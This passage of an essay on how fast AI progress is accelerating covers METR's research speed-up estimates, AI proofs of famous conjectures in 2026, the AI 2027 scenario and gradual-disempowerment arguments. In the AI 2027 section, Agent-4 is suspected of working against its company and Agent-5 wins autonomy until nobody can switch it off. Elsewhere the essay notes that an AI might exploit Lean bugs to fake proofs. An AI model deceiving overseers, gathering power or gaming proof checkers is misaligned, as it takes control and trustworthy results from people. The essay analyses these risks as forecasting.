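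Progress within the first year offers some evidence against a single jump. Mythos Preview scored unusually high when it appeared in the spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out that it might simply be larger than its predecessors, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone still fit that explanation. But newer models that Anthropic had kept for internal use continued the faster trend, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also saw Anthropic's figures on computing power, which outsiders had lacked.

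Telling a lasting doubling of the pace from a continuing rise is harder, and requires tracking the rate of improvement rather than the total score. The end of von Foerster's hyperbola was visible in the population growth rate decades before it was visible in the total. For AI, the equivalent measures are how much software efficiency improves in each round of development and how long each round takes, after allowing for new chips and staff. If the gains per round don't shrink while the rounds get shorter, the feedback loop is getting stronger. If each new model makes staff faster but the next gain is smaller, the speed-up will level off. Anthropic has some of these figures, but METR could not publish them.

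Some forecasts assume that the pace will keep rising. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who argued for years that takeoff would be gradual, now thinks AI might take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Anthropic considers it most likely that efficiency gains will keep compounding while people still set the direction of research. METR's data do not rule out any of these views, but they fit a single doubling of the pace at least as well.

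### Naam's estimate of the loop

Naam (2026), a writer on technology, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop is much too weak to run away. The essay appeared on September 27, while METR was still at work. Naam's reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks, that even impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Using a mathematical model, Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

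In terms of Fermi's pile, that corresponds to a k of 0.1 to 0.2. Like a pile below the threshold, AI research would still multiply its outside inputs, the chips and staff that companies keep adding, by 1 ÷ (1 − k). The loop would therefore make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster than those inputs would alone.

METR's later estimate allows a rough check. It assumes that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up and contributed nothing before October 2025, and that the new pace is steady. If the total speed-up is 1.9, Anthropic's speed-up without AI would have been about 1.18. The loop then multiplies progress by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6, which requires a k of 0.38. The table repeats this calculation for other figures that METR considers possible.

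| Total speed-up | Speed-up without AI | k | Times stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Naam's range therefore fits only the low end of METR's. At METR's central estimate, the loop would have to be two or three times as strong to sustain itself. At the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, it would have to be less than twice as strong. All these figures put k below 1, so Naam is probably right that the loop could not yet sustain itself.

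The table understates k if AI was already helping before October 2025, and overstates it if part of the current pace is a temporary burst that followed the arrival of good coding agents.

METR's finding is stronger evidence against another part of the essay, "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration." In September, outsiders had little evidence besides public models, but the clearest signs of acceleration came from unreleased ones. Naam allowed for such a surprise, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and asking for better data.

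k was close to zero when Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's code, and it should keep rising as AI takes over more of the work, unless the difficulty of finding improvements grows even faster. As with Fermi's nightly readings, the change from one measurement to the next matters most, so a new estimate from METR in six months would be more useful than a more precise version of this one.

### What AI researchers expected

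Some researchers had anticipated much of this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, just before the faster period began. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over AI research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

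The interviewees agreed much less about what would follow. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies, who see unreleased models but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The sample probably overstates concern in the field as a whole, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion," and asked participants to recommend others who had thought deeply about the subject.

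Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly for internal use, and that prediction has held up well so far. They thought companies would want to keep their lead over competitors and save scarce computing power for research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Others pointed out that AI companies have to sell products to keep raising money, and Anthropic does still release powerful models. But in 2026 its unreleased models made the acceleration visible, so the change could seem sudden to people who watched only the public releases.

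Participants disagreed on whether governments should set "red lines" that AI developers may not cross. Nearly all favored measures to make the companies' work more transparent.

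## Mathematics in 2026: sudden change in one profession

Between May and December 2026, AI settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including one from 1859. This sudden rise in machine ability is a much smaller change than a world war or an intelligence explosion, but it has already happened, and many of the people it affected wrote down their reactions within days.

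### From May to December

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found an arrangement that breaks this limit, though it raised the exponent of n only from 1 to 1 plus about 10⁻³⁸. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *Archive for May, 2026* that a human, Will Sawin, soon raised it to about 1.014.

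According to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, a polynomial formula that can be reversed near every point can be reversed everywhere. By July, Anthropic's Fable model had helped to produce a counterexample in three variables. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the formula in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so one cannot recover the starting point from the result. Anyone can check this with a few minutes of arithmetic. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample, because 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

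On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in that work, said, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is about as hard as finding the best answer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly 9 percent. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

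The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted three weeks later. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of values. The refutation by OpenAI's AI was released on October 26, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of a separate refutation ten days earlier with no human input.

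The Riemann hypothesis limits how much the number of primes up to n can differ from a simple estimate. One of the October papers had already shown that the difference is at most roughly n to the power 7/8, or about 100 trillion for n = 10¹⁶. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude that lowers the limit to roughly the square root of n, or about 100 million for the same n, as Riemann had thought likely.

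Four days later, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) described how Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, a major conjecture about algebraic computation, on the same day. Neither company can have been far ahead of the other.

On December 4 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the papers describe infinitely many counterexamples, and a computer has checked the proof for one of them, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

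### Was it a discontinuity?

AI Impacts would measure the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Leech and colleagues mention an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and the October release included apparent proofs for 90 of them. If mathematicians would otherwise have settled five a year, that is 18 years of progress in a day, or 45 years if they would have settled two a year. Nobody has a good record of the earlier rate, but most plausible figures would give a moderate discontinuity.

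Some of this suddenness arose because OpenAI released at least two weeks of work at once; many of the papers carry dates from September 23 onward. Some also arose from counting only open problems. A machine adds nothing to that count until it outdoes everyone who has tried a problem, so the count can stay near zero for decades while the machine improves. Similarly, the Atlantic crossing record did not reflect years of gains in airplane speed.

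FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, shows more of the progress leading up to the change, because people already know the answers to its problems. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

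Steady progress could produce a rise like that. A score of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19 on a typical problem, and 97.6 percent means odds of about 41 to 1. The odds therefore doubled between nine and ten times in 14 months, or about once every six weeks. The first and last scores in the table are real results, and the others are what the scores would have been if each doubling had taken the same amount of time.

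| Months after July 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 8 | 70% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

The score climbs from 12 to 86 percent in eight months, although the odds double every six weeks throughout. Someone who checked only at the start and ten months later would think that a particular event had caused the rise. Progress on open problems may be at an early point on a similar curve, since 9 percent is a low score. If the odds on OpenAI's 4,000 problems also doubled every six weeks, AI would solve half of them by about March 2027. That assumption is very uncertain, because the remaining problems may be far harder than the ones already solved.

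There had been other warnings. Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier AI systems struggled with grade school word problems, and by July 2025 two systems had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Many experts who followed this progress were surprised mainly by the date. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, had expected such a day "maybe something like one year later." The evening before the Riemann announcement, a dinner guest asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years off, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. The evidence does not show that ability jumped in 2026 as much as results did.

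### Shock, grief and a leaking pipe

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the October release, called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son taunted her, saying "a *robot* solved the math problem you worked on for your whole career."

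Moshkovitz found the proof nearly unreadable. In text messages that Aaronson reprinted, she compared it to the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and called its central construction "alien craziness." But she had always believed the conjecture, which many colleagues doubted, and she thought there was a lot to learn from the proof.

The website Proofs and Prompts invited mathematicians to send in their gut feelings and published them as *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had thought of the October result on primes as "complete science fiction." Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favorite trick of his in the solutions to two very different problems, and wanted mathematicians to "radically expand our view of what a mathematician is and does." Nicholas Williams felt sad for people who like solving problems. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried that bright young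 people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

Others were angry. Henry Wilton called the release "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for" and accused OpenAI of destroying the community's structures for money. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson thought this complaint deserved the mockery it received online, though he also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

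People who write to a website two days after a shock are probably not typical. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) found his colleagues' responses generally positive and encouraging, but he published it on October 5, the day before the release.

People whose own ideas appeared in a proof found it easier to be excited. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Kim Morrison (2026) was "very excited" because one of OpenAI's two arguments uses tools Morrison had helped to invent. The computer-checked proof used the other argument, so Morrison set up a public project to check the one using these tools too, and invited readers to have their AIs work on it.

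Some people were barely moved. Wu noticed colleagues insisting that the problems AI had solved in their fields were not very important. By November even Aaronson's son said he was no longer surprised. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) had complained of a "shell game" in which people name an achievement that would alarm them, then choose a harder one when AI reaches it. He writes that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have accepted AI solving major mathematical problems as a sign to panic.

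People who felt shock also got over it quickly. Aaronson (2026) wrote *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* in reaction to an exact answer to a question from the 1960s about how fast computers can multiply large matrices. In it, he wrote that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then five days old, "already feels like last week's news." Ordinary life also went on. When he told Moshkovitz that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world within 12 to 18 months, she replied that they should still fix the leak in their house.

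### What changed at work

Many theorems have the form "if this hypothesis is true, then that problem is hard." Computer scientists had used such theorems, with the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it, to justify not looking for fast algorithms for a long list of other problems. Both hypotheses have now been refuted, so the theorems, though still valid, no longer show that those problems are hard. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, described these consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) and reported that people in the field first responded by posting simpler proofs of the refutation within days.

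This does not make the problems easy. An algorithm that took 2 to the power √n steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for any computer. Mathematicians had also published many theorems that assumed the Unique Games Conjecture and many that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. These theorems now hold unconditionally.

Research also became more of a race. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out their own milestone result because they heard rumors of an AI proof. According to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026), Tao warned that people may stop sharing problems they hope to work on themselves.

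Mathematicians wanted to solve the Navier–Stokes problem because the attempt would produce new methods. The answer itself matters little to weather forecasters, who already know how well their models work. On September 3, Tao (2026) feared that an AI solution might arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances." OpenAI announced its solution five days later. Cohn (2026) makes a related argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, that people who lack understanding cannot work out which answers they need.

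### What people still control

Mathematicians could not have stopped this, because OpenAI chose the problems and the date. It published on the recommendation of an advisory group of distinguished mathematicians, but the Association for Human Mathematics points out that the same group had asked companies not to test advanced problems on internal models at all. No one can reverse the change now that the problems have been solved.

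They do control what they accept as proved. Alpöge's proof has no readable version, and he said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed for such cases:

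- Does the formal statement mean what the original problem meant?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not an altered one?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's core?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three questions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checking all 175,187 files within a day, partly with a second, independently written checker, and finding no errors. The first question needs a person who understands the problem, but it was fairly easy here because people had already written the Riemann hypothesis into Lean's standard library. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain that library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

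Only 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) warns that an AI with a strong enough motive could probably use Lean's remaining bugs to "prove" something false. He saw no sign of this, and no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted by then. But a certificate covers only the code, and Torres describes a paper whose three authors found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

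People can also still choose the questions. Williams pointed out that mathematicians have to identify good conjectures as well as prove them. Expert guidance seems to matter most for the hardest problems, since most of the October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. In late October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to plan for what comes next, according to Planet Musings (2026). Their working groups covered research evaluation, open-source tools, and cooperation with AI companies.

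### Why checkable fields change first

OpenAI's model failed on about nine out of ten problems, but this hardly mattered because each published result took only about three hours of ordinary computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A drug company with the same success rate would have to pay for about nine failed clinical trials, each lasting years, to get one working drug.

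Easy checking also helps during training, because it lets models make their own training data. A finished proof needs no factory, permit or customer. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines and was complete as soon as somebody had done the arithmetic.

Even within mathematics, the work that computers cannot check has moved more slowly. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results announced on November 20 by how well people have digested them. The proof about one set of fluid equations is readable, the proof about another still needs to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof exists only as code. Two days later, Rubinstein had a 265-page explanation of the Riemann proof, written with help from three AI systems, but that draft still rests on 13 unproved hypotheses. Aaronson expects people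 to need years, because human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds."

AI also helps people read proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. This fits the same pattern, because it is easier to verify a reported mistake than an explanation of an idea.

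Practical benefits may take longest. Aaronson knew of no direct applications of the October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas behind them. Fields that depend on laboratories, construction or public consent will therefore probably change more slowly than mathematics did. AI research falls in between, because researchers can test new code quickly but full-scale training runs take longer.

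## The AI 2027 scenario and the forecasts of gradual change

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed written account of a fast takeoff. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and has a superintelligence by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster. They and three co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

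AI 2027, published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, though its median forecasts were somewhat later. In its scenario, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to being better than everyone at everything. AI 2027 considered it plausible that this would happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

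Other forecasters expect much slower change. Some think people will need decades to put AI to full use, and others think people could lose control so gradually that nobody could say when it happened.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The story's takeoff starts with a "superhuman coder." OpenBrain could use 5 percent of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies of this AI as it has researchers, and each copy would finish programming tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best person, and a superintelligence is vastly better at all intellectual work.

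In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI or additional chips, and then how much AI would shorten that time. A speed-up of 5 means that a week of work on algorithms with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% interval) | Speed-up | Years to the next milestone without AI |
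|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | assumed | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | |

For example, 19 years of human work would take about nine months at a speed-up of 25 and four weeks at 250. The speed-up rises during the work, so the simulation gives about four months. The central estimates in the last column add up to 118 years of human research, which take nine months in the scenario.

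Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that these figures are mostly educated guesses. Their 80 percent interval for the 95-year gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The largest speed-ups are the hardest to justify. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the story, describes four remarkable achievements that a 2,500-fold speed-up might require. AI would have to choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

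The middle of the range looks less extravagant. In September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI that thinks about 50 times as fast as people, equivalent to at least 15 million researchers. They speed up work on algorithms only 50-fold, because they run short of computing power for experiments. The formula that Ho and Whitfill used gives a speedup of the same order, about 25-fold, if 15 million researchers replace 1,000 and the number of chips stays the same.

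### What the public sees

OpenBrain numbers its models, and the public gets each one late, in a weaker form, or not at all.

| Month in 2027 | Speed-up | Inside OpenBrain | Best OpenBrain model the public can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | Every researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies | Agent-1 |
| March | 4 | Agent-3 automates programming | Agent-1 |
| June | 10 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | Agent-1 |
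| September | 50 | Agent-4 makes a year of progress every week | Agent-3-mini |

Most people get their first sign that something big has happened when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July. They hear of Agent-4 only in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo from researchers who suspect that the model is working against the company. America's allies are almost as badly informed. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as release to outside customers, so the promise didn't cover models used only inside the company.

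If the missing months are filled in smoothly, the speed-ups from January to September add up to about ten years of algorithmic progress, around six of them in August and September. Yet the speed-up at most slightly more than doubles from one month to the next, so a chart kept inside OpenBrain would show a steep but continuous curve.

### How the forecast has fared

The authors have since revised their forecasts in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than their previous model had. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that the world was moving at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace, and that at 65 percent the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

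The dates then moved closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the project thought events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI and calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

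A simpler comparison gives a smaller lead. "AI 2027" assumes that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and chips for the rest, so a 1.7-fold speed-up overall means that work on algorithms goes about 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain passes that level around the end of 2026. By this comparison, Anthropic was perhaps two months ahead of the scenario when METR finished its work in late October.

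METR's estimate also exposed a problem with the forecasters' model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues have not worked out why the model put the chance so low. The error is a good reason to change the forecast, but also to be cautious about their earliest new date for a superhuman AI researcher, February 2027. That date comes from the same model, after they adjusted it to match METR's figure. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

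Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only research on AI. Outperforming experts in every other field may require data from those fields, which faster AI research does not automatically supply. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training. Doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would alone have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

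Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic staff's reports of how much faster AI makes them. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question: how much of the staff they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was only 40 percent, from which Tadepalli infers that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast. But that answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

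The point about computing power matters most for the forecast, because better AI helps to produce better AI, but buying chips for experiments does not help a company buy more chips in the same way. If chips explain much of Anthropic's speed-up, the feedback loop is weaker than Lifland and colleagues assume.

The story's other predictions for 2026 have a mixed record. Its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation," was roughly accurate. Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, and the story predicted six. In the story, China's government also merges the country's AI projects, which doesn't seem to have happened.

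Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, according to a comment by Kokotajlo on the blog Second Thoughts. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $2.5 to $3 trillion by the end of 2026. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, and its shares have since risen, bringing its value to nearly $2.2 trillion.

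Readers disagree most about the scenario's central prediction, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimated that this speed-up had grown at only 17 percent of the pace they predicted. Kokotajlo explains that they had overestimated the speed-up at the scenario's start in 2025, and that it has risen about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower starting point. That is a fair explanation, though it also means that they misjudged the then-current value of the most important number in their forecast.

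### Why a smooth change can feel like a break

If a company keeps its strongest systems private, the public sees progress in steps. At today's pace, a model that a company uses privately for three months before releasing it is a few months ahead of what the public has. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027, the same three months would contain twelve and a half years of algorithmic progress, so the release would look like a jump.

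Institutions also make decisions at fixed intervals. Legislatures set budgets once a year, and voters choose governments every few years. In the scenario, a legislature that discussed AI in January 2027 and not again until October would have ten years of progress to absorb in one session. A student who began a four-year computer science degree in 2023 would graduate a few months after the scenario's AI could do everything the degree teaches.

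People take warnings less seriously when earlier ones seemed false. In the darker of AI 2027's two endings, people remember predictions of AI-made bioweapons and mass disinformation that never came true, so they dismiss the critics who say the newest AI is gathering power. It would be easy to make the same mistake about the pond. If a neighbor warned every month for a year that the lily pads were about to cover the water, and was right only the twelfth time, the owner would have good reason to ignore that last warning after eleven wrong ones.

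A series of small steps can also be impossible to reverse. In AI 2027, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four after the leak to keep using Agent-4, which already runs the company's computer security and is designing its successor, Agent-5. Within a few months, most senior officials rely so heavily on Agent-5's advice that losing it would feel like being abandoned by a best friend. Each decision looks reasonable to the people making it, but together the decisions leave nobody able to switch the system off.

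Because of these things, the change would shock anyone who had not followed it closely, and people who could not get their old work or standing back would have reason to grieve. Many mathematicians reacted this way to the results of October 2026, and many got over it within weeks. But their jobs and daily lives mostly continued, which might not be true in a wider transition.

People may also feel the shock at the wrong time. In AI 2027, the public panics in October 2027, when the committee could still stop. By the December holidays the economy is booming and people are optimistic, although AI 2027 says this was probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.

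### Adoption as the speed limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), appeared in the same month as *AI 2027* and offers an alternative to it. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which both transformed the world. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool that people can control and that its effects will arrive over decades, not that it is unimportant.

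"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides on the argument, Narayanan uses language models as an example of an invention and a code editor built on one as an example of an innovation, or product. Diffusion begins when people use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as they change how they work to take advantage of it. A laboratory can speed up invention, but the later stages depend on customers, managers, regulators and courts.

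Electricity shows how long it can take to benefit from a new technology. At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A better motor would not have removed the need to rebuild factories and retrain staff.

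Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and institutions are cautious. They also think that benchmarks predict economic effects poorly. An AI can pass a law exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because much of that job involves clients, incomplete facts and responsibility for the result. In a later post, they conclude that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

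*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't mean AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

The most serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is AI research. A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy it, test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators, whereas an AI company can use its own model without anyone's permission on the day it finishes training. The slow stages of adoption they describe therefore hardly apply to the feedback loop that matters most for a takeoff, in which AI speeds up AI research. Experiments still take time, but they slow invention rather than adoption.

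The argument for gradual change is much stronger outside the AI companies than inside them. In AI 2027, factories reach a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, and governments have to create special zones without the usual rules to make this possible. If superintelligence did arrive in 2027, hospitals and building sites might still look much the same a year later. Slow change in those places would not be very reassuring if machines were already making the important decisions.

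### Losing control without an event

Gradual change could also end badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden leap in AI or an AI plotting to take over.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they cannot work without them. Employers need workers, who can quit, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, and the companies that own it can fund the state, those institutions have less reason to serve people. Citizens might then have much less influence, even if they can still vote.

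Competition drives the process. A company that lets AI make its decisions will beat one that waits for human approval, if the approval slows decisions without improving them. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in the others. A company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that depends on the company's taxes will listen. By the time most people object, they may have too little money or political influence to change course.

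Countries with large oil revenues are a partial precedent. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens, and many are undemocratic. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Norway's case suggests that people could keep control if they set up the right institutions before they lose their bargaining power.

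One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people will have AI on their side too. An assistant loyal to its user could explain a complicated law, notice when a company was gaining too much influence and help voters organize. This would help as long as ordinary people's assistants were about as capable as those of companies and governments.

Another reply is that a gradual process leaves time to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that time is not enough if every step benefits the people who take it and no single step is alarming. These incentives are real, but Kulveit and colleagues have not established how strong they are. They would be weak as long as human judgment added something that customers would pay for or voters wanted, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

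This forecast differs from *AI 2027* partly in speed. In the scenario, Agent-5 gives excellent advice, trades favors and wins more autonomy each time it proves useful, rather than seizing power by force in 2027. This process takes a few months in the story, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could take much longer.

### The evidence at the end of 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), so AI has not put most people out of work. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people every month. Meanwhile, data centers have lifted construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

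*1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people companies never hired rather than from layoffs. Many of them will have taken other work or stayed in education, so the unemployment rate doesn't count them.

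The study names AI as a possible cause. But the decline started less than five months after ChatGPT's release, so AI can hardly explain how it began. Higher interest rates and a hiring boom during the pandemic are more likely explanations for the first year or two. AI may well explain more of the decline now.

People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's figure at 1.2 billion. This is evidence against the idea that adoption must be slow, but it is weaker than it seems, because user counts include both someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week and a programmer who hands it most of the day's work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the second kind of use, which the number of users measures poorly.

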